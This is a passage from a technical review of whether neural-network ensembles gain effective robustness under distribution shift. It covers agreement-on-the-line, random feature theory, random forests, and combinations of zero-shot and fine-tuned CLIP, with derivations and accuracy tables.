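If an ensemble is only another way to get a better model, it should improve predictions on the same images as a larger network does. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single WideResNet-18-4 of matching accuracy. For each test image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

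These correlations are less impressive than they look, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18 score. If that network does unusually badly on an image, almost any other model will improve on it. Even if the three models' scores were independent and equally variable, the improvements would have a correlation of 0.5.

The controls are better evidence. The team replaced one model in the pair to compare two single networks, or two ensembles, in the same way. They then tested whether the improvements of an ensemble and a single network matched less closely than those of two models of the same type. They found no significant difference in any comparison, on ordinary or shifted images. On CIFAR-10.1, for instance, the test statistic was at most 0.008, and a significant difference required a value above 0.15. With only 2,000 images, the test could miss a small difference.

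Abe and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's diversity on an image estimates how much better a larger network would do on it. High disagreement among the members, when used as a warning sign, therefore flags images that are hard for networks of this size, and many of these may be ordinary.

### Agreement between networks follows the accuracy line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a regularity that makes it possible to predict how fast disagreement grows under shift. They took pairs of networks, measured the share of images on which the two predicted the same class, and plotted this agreement on ordinary data against agreement on shifted data. They used the probit scale, as for accuracy. Across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks, three things tended to hold:

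- When accuracy follows a straight line, so does agreement.
- The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When accuracy doesn't follow a line, neither does agreement.

| Shifted test set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
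| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Among the shifts with a clear line, only CIFAR-10.2 had a statistically significant difference between the two slopes. The two models in a pair could have different architectures, or even be checkpoints from the same training run.

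Measuring agreement takes no labels, so Baek and colleagues used the agreement line to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data. Their estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on average for the shifts with a clear line, and by about 5 points for Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The method can also show when accuracy probably doesn't follow a line on a new dataset, in which case in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model.

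### What the agreement line implies for ensembles

By the bound of Theisen and colleagues, the share of errors that a majority vote removes can't exceed the disagreement-error ratio $d/e$. For $K$ classes they also proved a lower bound:

$$\frac{d}{e} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{members' mean error} - \text{error of the vote}}{\text{members' mean error}} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\cdot\frac{d}{e} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

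where $d$ is the disagreement rate and $e$ the average error rate. Both bounds need an assumption that the paper calls competence, which rules out strange ensembles. Images on which between 30% and 50% of members are wrong, for example, must be at least as common as images on which between 50% and 70% are wrong. The assumption held for ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1 and on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions that the team checked, so the bounds should apply under shift too.

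**Derivation.** The following combines the two papers' results. It assumes that the members' accuracy and their pairwise agreement lie exactly on one probit line with slope $a > 0$ and intercept $b$. Write $e$ and $d$ for error and disagreement on ordinary data, and $e'$ and $d'$ for the same quantities under shift. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-e') = a\,\Phi^{-1}(1-e) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(1-d') = a\,\Phi^{-1}(1-d) + b$$

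Subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept:

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-d') - \Phi^{-1}(1-e') = a\left[\Phi^{-1}(1-d) - \Phi^{-1}(1-e)\right]$$

The ratio of disagreement to error stays on the same side of 1 under shift. If ensemble members disagree less often than they err on in-distribution data, they also disagree less often than they err on shifted data.

The table uses invented networks with a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.21, close to the values for CIFAR-10.1.

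| | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Members' accuracy | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Members' pairwise agreement | 95.5% | 89.1% |
| Disagreement $d$ | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| Error $e$ | 6.0% | 13.3% |
| Ratio $d/e$ | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Under shift, disagreement among ensemble members more than doubles, which makes ensembles look promising. But errors also more than double, so the ratio of disagreement to error hardly changes.

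The Brier identity gives the gain from averaging. Suppose each member puts all its probability on one class and the ensemble has many members. A member's Brier score is 2 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it averages $2e$, and the variance is exactly $d$. Averaging therefore removes $d/(2e)$ of the Brier score, which is 37.5% on ordinary data and 41% under shift.

This derivation doesn't put the ensemble on the accuracy line. Suppose the ensemble removes 20% of its members' errors on ordinary data, which raises accuracy from 94% to 95.2%. If it also removed 20% under shift, it would reach 89.3%, about three quarters of a point above the 88.6% the line predicts for a single network with 95.2% ordinary accuracy. To stay on the line, it would have to remove only about 14% of errors under shift.

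Such a fall may occur because voting can discard correct answers as well as fix mistakes. If four of five networks are right about an image, voting corrects the one mistake. If only two are right about a harder image and the other three choose the same wrong class, voting discards two correct answers. Both images add to the disagreement rate, but only the first adds to the ensemble's gain, and images of the second kind become more common as errors increase. This would fit the CIFAR-10-C results of Zamyatin and colleagues, in which the deep ensemble removed a much smaller share of errors at the highest severity than on clean images, although its members still disagreed a good deal at that severity.

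The bounds of Theisen and colleagues are too loose to settle the question. With ten classes, the lower bound on the share of errors a vote removes is $1.8\,d/e - 2.6$, which is negative whenever $d/e$ is below 1.44. For the invented networks, the bounds are consistent with a vote removing anywhere from none to 82% of the errors under shift. The agreement line therefore weakens the main argument for effective robustness, that disagreement grows unusually fast under shift, but does not rule out a small effect.

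### When averaging many networks equals widening one

A stronger argument comes from the random feature regressors of Dern and colleagues, for which a large ensemble and a very wide model make nearly identical predictions. Such a regressor has the form

$$h(x) = \frac{\theta_1\,\phi(\omega_1, x) + \dots + \theta_D\,\phi(\omega_D, x)}{\sqrt D}$$

Each $\omega_i$ is drawn at random and then fixed, and training fits only the weights $\theta_i$. With $\phi(\omega, x) = \max(0, \omega\cdot x)$, this is a network with one hidden layer whose first layer keeps its random starting values. The number of features $D$ corresponds to the network's width.

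When $D$ exceeds the number of training examples $N$, many choices of weights fit the training labels perfectly. Without regularisation, gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest weights. The ensemble members share the training set and differ only in their random features, much as the members of a deep ensemble differ in their random initialisation.

As one such model gets wider, its prediction approaches a fixed function:

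$$h_\infty(x) = k_N(x)^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $k(x, x')$ is the average of $\phi(\omega, x)\,\phi(\omega, x')$ over the random draws, $K$ contains its values for all pairs of training inputs, $k_N(x)$ contains its values between $x$ and each training input, and $y$ contains the training labels. Dern and colleagues' main theorem is that the average of infinitely many models of *finite* width, each with $D > N$, is the same function $h_\infty$ at every input $x$. If so, the large ensemble and the very wide model have the same error on any test data, including ordinary and foggy images.

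The proof splits each feature's value at a new input into two parts. One part is a linear combination of the feature's values at the training inputs. The other part, $w_\perp$, is what remains, and it has no correlation with the training values. The linear part produces $h_\infty$. The leftover part adds a term proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_\perp^\top W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1}\right]$$

where $W$ holds the rescaled training features, and the theorem requires this expectation to be zero. It is zero for Gaussian features, because uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. Dern and colleagues state that it is also zero under much weaker conditions that allow $w_\perp$ to depend on $W$.

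Exact equality can fail under those weaker conditions. Suppose there is one training input, with label 1, where each feature is independently 1 or 2 with equal chance, and every feature is 1 at the test input. These features are bounded and never zero, so they meet the paper's conditions. A member with two features, whose training values are $b_1$ and $b_2$, predicts $(b_1 + b_2)/(b_1^2 + b_2^2)$. This is 1 with probability 1/4, 0.6 with probability 1/2 and 0.5 with probability 1/4, so an infinite ensemble predicts 0.675. The infinitely wide model predicts $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. The predictions differ because the leftover part, though uncorrelated with the training values, still depends on them, and the matrix inverse is sensitive to that dependence.

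The gap shrinks quickly as members get wider. With 20 features per member, the ensemble in this example predicts about 0.605. The theorem is therefore best read as exact for Gaussian features and a good approximation for other features when the members are wide. The paper's experiments are consistent with this. With six training points, the average of 10,000 models showed no visible difference from the infinitely wide model. On California house prices, the difference between a large ensemble and a very wide model was substantial when members had fewer features than there were training examples, and fell sharply once they had more. Small neural networks showed a similar but less sharp drop.

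### Equal budgets and the line for squared error

Real ensembles have a handful of members, so the finite case matters more. For Gaussian features, Dern and colleagues give the variance of one model's prediction at input $x$:

$$\text{Var}\bigl[h(x)\bigr] = r_\perp^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|_k^2}{D - N - 1}$$

The factor $r_\perp^2(x)$ is larger for inputs that resemble the training data less, and $\|h_\infty\|_k$ measures the complexity of the limiting function. An ensemble of $M$ such models divides the variance by $M$. For one model with all $MD$ features, the denominator of the variance becomes $MD - N - 1$.

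With the paper's 12 training examples and 200 features per member, an ensemble of four has about 5% more variance than a single model of the same total size. With only 15 features per member, it would have about six times the variance of the equivalent single model. In this theory, a single model of the same total size is therefore never worse than the ensemble, and it is much better when the members can only just fit their training data.

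The formula also shows why ensembles and single models share a line. The expected squared error on any test distribution is a bias part $B$, which comes from $h_\infty$ and is the same for every width and every ensemble size, plus the variance. The variance is the average of $r_\perp^2(x)$ over the test data, written $S$, times a factor that depends only on the width and number of the models. That factor is the same for ordinary and shifted data. Eliminating it gives

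$$\text{Err}_{\text{OOD}} = B_{\text{OOD}} + \frac{S_{\text{OOD}}}{S_{\text{ID}}}\,\bigl(\text{Err}_{\text{ID}} - B_{\text{ID}}\bigr)$$

Single models of every width and ensembles of every size lie on this line. Suppose a single model has an error of 0.14 on ordinary data and 0.32 under shift, and bias accounts for 0.10 and 0.20 of these. Averaging four such models reduces the errors to 0.11 and 0.23. The error falls three times as much under shift because the variance among the models is three times as large there, so the ensemble stays exactly on the line. A single model wide enough to reach 0.11 on ordinary data would also reach 0.23 under shift.

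Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, found a matching result for single models with a different analysis. They let the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features grow together, with Gaussian inputs whose covariance changes between training and testing. As the width varied, the relationship between in-distribution and shifted error was exactly linear without regularisation and approximately linear with it. This relationship did not hold for models with fewer features than training examples.

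The theory also gives a reason for the per-image correlations that Abe and colleagues found. If the average member predicts $h_\infty$, the variance among members at an input is the expected squared distance between one member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so members disagree most where widening a member would change its prediction most. Dern and colleagues note that this variance matches a Gaussian process's uncertainty only for Gaussian features. In their experiments with the $\max(0, \omega\cdot x)$ features, the two differed substantially.

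This argument depends on all members having the same expected prediction. Networks of different architectures don't have the same one, so the argument doesn't cover mixed ensembles.

### Real networks are finite, regularised and learn their features

Regularisation is the easiest complication to handle. Dern and colleagues proved that, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model differ by at most $C\lambda$ for some constant $C$, so they stay nearly equal under a little regularisation. But the result doesn't show how large $C$ is for a real network, and practitioners often train with several kinds of regularisation at once.

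A deeper problem is that the random feature model leaves out feature learning. In that model, extra width only reduces the randomness around a fixed expected prediction. A real network changes its features during training, and a wider network may learn different ones, so its expected prediction can change with width. Averaging copies of a small network can't reproduce that change. The image experiments suggest that the difference is real. The theory predicts that an ensemble and a single network of the same total size perform equally, but the WideResNet-18-4 needed about four times as many weights as the whole ResNet-18 ensemble to match it. Yet the matched pair performed almost identically on CIFAR-10.1. How efficiently a model uses its weights may therefore affect where it falls on the line but not the line itself.

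The small neural networks that Dern and colleagues compared at equal budgets do learn features, and the theory's prediction held for them. But these were three-layer networks, 256 units wide, trained on 12,000 rows of house-price data, which is quite different from classifying photographs.

Whether the members fit their training data perfectly also matters. Theisen and colleagues varied the width and batch size of ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10. Every ensemble with a disagreement-error ratio below 1 consisted of networks with zero training error. The ratio was high around the point where networks could just fit the data and often dropped sharply beyond it. Twenty-five separately pretrained BERT language models, fine-tuned on small text datasets, also had ratios below 1 and gained little from ensembling. Bayesian ensembles, whose members are sampled from a distribution over weights and don't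 fit the training data exactly, had ratios above 1 and gained much more.

The theory therefore predicts small gains and little effective robustness for large networks, and makes no clear prediction for networks too small to fit their data. AlexNet is probably too small to fit ImageNet. Abe and colleagues' AlexNet ensembles showed about the same diversity at fixed uncertainty on ImageNetV2 as on ordinary images, so the pattern may also hold for networks the theory doesn't cover, though this evidence comes from only one architecture.

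### Trees are different

Decision trees are the clearest case in which averaging several models is not interchangeable with enlarging one. A tree splits the inputs into cells and predicts from the training examples in each cell. Once it fits the training data perfectly, the splitting rule has nothing left to improve and the tree stops growing, so no larger single tree could replace the forest. Theisen and colleagues found that the disagreement-error ratio of random forests rose with tree size up to that point and then stayed constant, while for random feature classifiers it fell again.

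On CIFAR-10-C fog, Baek and colleagues found that the accuracy of random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other older methods lay on the same line as that of neural networks, but the older methods' agreement followed a line with a different slope and intercept. The derivation from the agreement line therefore applies only to neural networks.

*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) proves that ensembles can matter more as the shift gets stronger, for a relative of the random forest in which each member randomly divides the input space into cells. To predict at a point, the ensemble averages the labels of training examples that share a cell with the point in any member's division. With more members, these cells cover a larger region around the point, which matters when shift has left few training examples nearby.

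Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly work through a case where test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and training inputs have density $(\alpha+1)x^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger shift. With $\alpha = 2$, a tenth of the test inputs lie below 0.1, but only one training input in a thousand does. The quantity they use to control the variance is infinite for ensembles with $\alpha$ members or fewer. With at least $\alpha + 2$ members (four when $\alpha = 2$), the ensemble's error shrinks at the best possible rate as the training set grows.

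This theoretical benefit of averaging grows with the severity of the shift, which is close to what people hoped for from deep ensembles. But the result concerns regression with one input variable, and it describes how fast errors shrink with more data. It doesn't compare the ensemble with single models that are equally accurate on in-distribution data. Also, an infinite value of the controlling quantity shows only that this proof method gives no useful guarantee for small ensembles, which might do better in practice.

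Random forests are also ensembles, and on fog they were not visibly above the line that neural networks follow. An ensemble can therefore be much more accurate than its members, for reasons the random feature theory doesn't cover, and still have about the accuracy under shift that its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

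## Mixed ensembles that rise above the line

The mixed ensembles of Abe and colleagues stayed on the baseline, but their members were all trained on the same dataset, and single models of that kind also lie close to the line. The ensembles that rise above it combine networks that learned different things, usually because their training data or objectives differed. In the best-documented cases, one member is already well above the line on its own, so the ensemble's effective robustness may come from that member rather than from averaging.

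### Single models that start above the line

Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained networks rise above the line during fine-tuning and then return to it. They also compared these networks' predictions with those of ordinary models using dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It is low among ordinary ImageNet models, which tend to get the same images wrong. It was higher for a network pretrained on 300 million images when fine-tuning stopped at the peak of its effective robustness. Every ordinary model in the testbed misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, and the best of the effectively robust networks got 237 of them right, about one in ten.

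Larger and more varied pretraining data gave a higher peak in effective robustness. Further fine-tuning removed the advantage on ImageNetV2, but the network kept some of it on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Andreassen and colleagues tried to prevent the loss, for instance by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. With this method, a ResNet-18 kept 63% accuracy on its original task instead of 39%, but its effective robustness did not improve. None of their methods produced a single network that was both highly accurate on ordinary images and well above the line.

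### Averaging a standard model and a robust one

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, instead combined a standard model with a "robust" model, which gives up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. On ImageNet, for example, the robust model is zero-shot CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "photo of an apple" and needs no ImageNet training. On other datasets, it is a pretrained network with only its last layer retrained, or a network that is not given location or climate data, which could mislead it in other regions.

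The method fits one temperature to each model on held-out ID data so that the model's mean confidence equals its accuracy, then averages the two models' probabilities. It uses no shifted data. The table shows accuracy in percent on five of the eleven natural shifts and the averages over all eleven.

| Shift | ID: standard | ID: robust | ID: ensemble | OOD: standard | OOD: robust | OOD: ensemble |
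|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subtypes of 30 object classes | 93.6 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| New species of 17 animal classes | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Land cover, tested in Africa | 76.9 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Cropland, tested in new US states | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Faces, tested on people in hats | 90.4 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
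| Average over all natural shifts | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |

On average, the ensemble beats the standard model by 1.6 points on ordinary data and the robust model by 2.2 points under shift. It matches or beats the better of the two on ten of the eleven shifts. However, the trade-off it is meant to solve isn't present in every dataset. On the face data, the robust model also has better ID accuracy, so the ensemble does little more than match it.

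Calibrating the members before averaging helps here, although it tends to harm ensembles of similar networks. If the standard model is much more overconfident than the robust one, it dominates the average. Over these shifts and three harder ones described below, averaging reached 74.7% OOD accuracy with calibration and 73.1% without. Weighting the members to maximise ID accuracy did worse than either, at 72.1%. On ImageNet, this weighting raised ID accuracy from 82.1% to 82.7% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 73.1% to 64.7%, because the standard model does better on ordinary images.

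### When a feature reverses its meaning

Kumar and colleagues also worked out when the method should fail. They assume that the standard model relies on features that predict the label only in the training data, such as the background, and that the two models' outputs are independent once the true class is known. Whether the method fails then depends on how the shift changes those features.

Suppose a test image shows a landbird, and the robust model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.75. If the shift has removed the background cue, the standard model has no evidence either way and gives 0.5. The average is 0.625, so the ensemble is right. If the background is instead water, which nearly always appeared with waterbirds in training, the standard model gives "landbird" only 0.05. The average falls to 0.40, and the ensemble is wrong. When a feature's link to the label reverses like this, the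 standard model's evidence should count against its own prediction, but ID data can't reveal the reversal. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the ensemble's OOD accuracy then lies between those of its two members.

Their experiments support this. On three datasets of birds, sentence pairs and online comments, all built to have such reversals, the standard models averaged 61% accuracy on the worst-off group and the robust models 83%. The published averages imply about 75% for the ensembles. The robust model alone is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects a reversal.

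### Right answers from two wrong members

An ensemble can also classify an image correctly when both of its members get it wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found many such images for WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of zero-shot CLIP and a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Because it averages weights rather than predictions, WiSE-FT produces a single network and isn't a deep ensemble in the usual sense.

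Both members were right and the combination wrong on about 0.5% of images, on ImageNet and on each of five shifted test sets. Images that only the combination got right were more common, especially under shift. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the difference between these two shares was larger than the combination's accuracy advantage over its better member. On ImageNet-R, among images that exactly one member got right, the combination got fewer right than its better member did, because the fine-tuned network was often confidently wrong.

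Their explanation is that the members rely on different misleading features. In their toy example, every dog in the training data is black and on a floor, every cow has dotted fur and stands on grass, and every camel has brown fur and stands on sand. One model learns the animal's shape and the background. The other learns the shape and the fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass:

| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel | Prediction |
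|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | cow |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | camel |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | dog |

Both models assign some probability to "dog" because of the animal's shape, but their errors favor different animals, so averaging halves the probability each error adds. A majority vote couldn't recover the dog because neither model ranks it first. Averaging wouldn't help if both models had learned the background, because both would then predict "cow".

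Lin and colleagues turn this into a model that allows exact calculation. There are three classes, and each feature acts like one vote. A network uses two dependable features, which always vote for the true class, and three misleading ones. Under shift, each misleading feature breaks loose with probability $p$ and votes for a class at random, so it votes for any particular wrong class with probability $p/3$. The network fails in two ways:

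- All three misleading features vote for the same wrong class, which then wins by 3 to 2. There are two wrong classes, so the probability is $2(p/3)^3$.
- Two vote for one wrong class and the third for the other. The first wrong class ties with the true one at 2 votes each, and the network loses half of the ties. The probability of an error is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 6(p/3)^3$.

Together these give an error of $5p^3/27$, or 13.5% at $p = 0.9$. (The paper's proposition has $p^3/9$, which would be 8.1%, but its own simulation agrees with 13.5%.) Averaging two such networks that share no features gives four dependable votes and six misleading ones. The error becomes

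$$\frac{2p^5}{81} + \frac{17p^6}{729}$$

which is 2.7% at $p = 0.9$. Every model in this theory is almost perfect on ordinary data, so the whole gain is effective robustness.

However, the same formulas give exactly the same error for one network that uses all ten features. So in this theory, averaging raises accuracy above the line only if single networks leave out useful features.

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues made images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of each patch matched the digit perfectly. At test time, each patch took a random colour with probability $p$. The networks they trained were small and differed only in their random initialization.

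| Test data | Two single networks | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 different patches, $p = 0.7$ | 71.1%, 71.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| 32 different patches, $p = 0.9$ | 26.0%, 26.6% | 29.3% | 34.5% |
| 32 identical patches, $p = 0.7$ | 37.4%, 37.6% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

With 32 different patches, each network relied on its own subset of them, and averaging helped a lot. With identical patches the networks had only one misleading feature to learn, and averaging did nothing. (The column for 16 networks comes from a separate set of runs.)

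At $p = 0.1$ both single networks already scored 100% on the different patches, so better ID accuracy can't explain the gain at $p = 0.7$. This same-architecture ensemble gained more under shift than its ID accuracy predicts, and random starting weights were enough to cause the gain. The data are extreme, though, with 32 interchangeable shortcuts, of which a network needs only a few to fit the training set. The results on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 suggest that copies of one architecture are usually too similar for this effect to matter on photographs.

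### Combining weights, pruning and augmentation

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, compared pruning, data augmentation and "ensembling", three interventions that can lift a model above the line. Their "ensembling", like WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. They tested 33 such combinations from three sizes of CLIP, alongside 28 standard ImageNet models and five models trained to resist corruption.

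ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy reasonably well for most models on most shifts, but much worse for the CLIP combinations. A better predictor for those was how much a model's answers changed when the researchers altered an image's Fourier amplitudes, which describe how strongly each fine or coarse pattern is present, and the relation often had an $R^2$ of 0.9 or more. The other two interventions, augmentation and pruning, were less general. Augmentation helped most when it resembled the shift. The effects of pruning depended on the architecture and the corruption, and one type of pruning produced an inverse trend between ID and OOD accuracy on high-frequency noise.

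The combinations in these results don't follow the ordinary line, but combining may not be the reason. Every combination includes zero-shot CLIP, which is far above the line on its own.

### Did averaging add robustness or pass it on?

Three comparisons can separate the two possibilities. The ensemble's OOD accuracy should be higher than its best member's, or else using that member alone would be better under shift. The ensemble should be above the baseline line, or else it has no effective robustness. And it should be further above the line than a straight mix of its members, which answers each image by picking one member at random. If the mix picks member 1 with probability $\lambda$, its accuracies are

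$$\text{acc}_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\text{acc}_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\text{acc}_2$$

on both ID and OOD data. The mix passes on whatever robustness its members have and adds none. With equal weights in the ensemble, $\lambda = 0.5$ is the natural choice.

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report effective robustness for these models, but it can be calculated for ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues fitted the line

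$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = 0.9225\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) - 0.4896$$

to ordinary ImageNet models. The table applies it to both studies. For Kumar and colleagues it uses the plain average of probabilities, without calibration.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues: fine-tuned CLIP | 81.7 | 71.5 | 70.9 | +0.6 |
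| Kumar and colleagues: zero-shot CLIP | 68.4 | 61.9 | 55.5 | +6.4 |
| Straight mix of these two | 75.1 | 66.7 | 62.9 | +3.8 |
| Average of their probabilities | 82.1 | 73.4 | 71.4 | +2.0 |
| Lin and colleagues: fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 | +0.5 |
| Lin and colleagues: zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 55.4 | +6.5 |
| Straight mix of these two | 74.8 | 66.4 | 62.6 | +3.8 |
| Average of their weights (WiSE-FT) | 81.7 | 72.8 | 70.9 | +1.9 |

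Both combinations beat their best member on ImageNetV2, and both are about 2 points above the line. With 10,000 test images the standard error is about 0.4 points, so this is unlikely to be chance. But both fail the third comparison. Going from the straight mix to the averaged probabilities raises accuracy by 7 points on ImageNet and 6.7 on ImageNetV2, less than the 8.5 points the line predicts for that ImageNet gain. Averaging improved accuracy but added no effective robustness. The effective robustness came from zero-shot CLIP, and the combined model kept about a third of it.

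The order is the same on the logit scale, where distances at 68% and 82% accuracy are easier to compare. The mix is 0.17 above the line, and the averaged probabilities are 0.10 above it. This order also fits the theoretical result, proved for a simplified Gaussian model, that an ensemble is no further from the line than its members are on average.

An ensemble that passes on the robustness of one of its members is still useful. Zero-shot CLIP is far above the line but 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned networks, which are barely above it. Combining them keeps the higher accuracy and part of the robustness, which Andreassen and colleagues could not get from a single network.

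WiSE-FT's advantage over a single CLIP network fine-tuned with mixup depends on the shift. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the mixup network scored 72.7% on ImageNetV2, almost the same as WiSE-FT's 72.8%. Averaged over all five shifted test sets, it scored 56.8%, compared with 63.0% for WiSE-FT.

A control experiment by Kumar and colleagues also suggests that the gain comes from the robust member. On six datasets, they compared the mixed pair with a pair of standard models and a pair of robust models, after calibrating all the models.

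| Pair | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

Replacing one model in the robust pair with a standard model raised ID accuracy by about 2 points but OOD accuracy by only 0.3. If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy on these datasets, the mixed pair has less effective robustness than the robust pair.

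Part of the robustness the ensembles inherit may also be an artefact of using ImageNet as the only ID test set, a problem Shi and colleagues found with models trained on captioned pictures. Adding a second ID test set of captioned pictures would probably shrink the +6.4, and with it the +2.0.

Abe and colleagues' mixed ensembles had no member like zero-shot CLIP, so averaging could carry over little effective robustness from the members. Averaging most clearly added effective robustness on the coloured digits, where the ensemble of two beat its better member by 7 points and the straight mix by about as much. Neither member was noticeably more robust than the other.

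### Deliberately diverse members and chosen weights

Two recent methods are designed to make ensembles more robust. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes the members differ to handle shifts in how common certain subgroups are, such as cows photographed in deserts. The method trains one network normally, freezes it, and replaces its final layer with many small classifiers. Each classifier stores one point, called a prototype, for each class and assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype.

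The classifiers train one after another, each on its own class-balanced sample of held-out data. An extra penalty pushes each new prototype away from the direction of the earlier ones for the same class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPS}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \ne j}\frac{\bigl|\langle p_i^{(k)}, p_j^{(k)}\rangle\bigr|}{n\,d}$$

Here $p_i^{(k)}$ is the prototype of classifier $i$ for class $k$, $n$ is the number of classifiers so far, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With one class, two classifiers and two dimensions, identical prototypes at (1, 0) give a penalty of $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$. Prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a penalty of zero, and the two classifiers must then rely on different features.

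On nine datasets, To and colleagues report that the method often beat earlier ones on worst-group accuracy without needing subgroup labels. These results do not test effective robustness, and the gain could come from diversity, the class-balanced retraining, or both. A single prototype classifier trained on the same balanced data is the right comparison for separating the two. Because all members share one frozen network, they can differ only in how they use the features it has already learned.

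Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, leave the members alone and choose their weights. The method addresses the problem that Kumar and colleagues met, that weights tuned on ordinary data can be poor under shift. It considers changes in how common each class is. Let $R(w, q)$ be the ensemble's average Brier score with weights $w$ when the classes have frequencies $q$, and let $q_{\text{ref}}$ be the ordinary frequencies. The user sets a target score $\tau$, and the method looks for the weights with the smallest fragility $\kappa$, the lowest value for which

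$$R(w, q) \le \tau + \kappa\,D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{for every } q$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the frequencies have moved, so $\kappa$ limits how fast the score can worsen as they do.

In an invented example with two equally common classes and a target Brier score of 0.35, one set of weights scores 0.10 on the first class and 0.50 on the second, an average of 0.30. Another scores 0.30 and 0.34, an average of 0.32. Tuning on ordinary data would pick the first set, but its fragility is about 0.38 because its score worsens quickly if the second class becomes more common. The method prefers the second set, which has a fragility of zero because no mixture of the classes can push its score above 0.34, which is below the target.

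Cetinkaya and colleagues report that the method beat other robust training and weighting methods on four text datasets, two with artificial changes in class frequency and two with natural shifts. On one, a question-classification task, it also beat every individual member at all levels of shift, so it did more than select the most stable member. Calculating its effective robustness would require fitting a line to single models under the same changes in class frequency.
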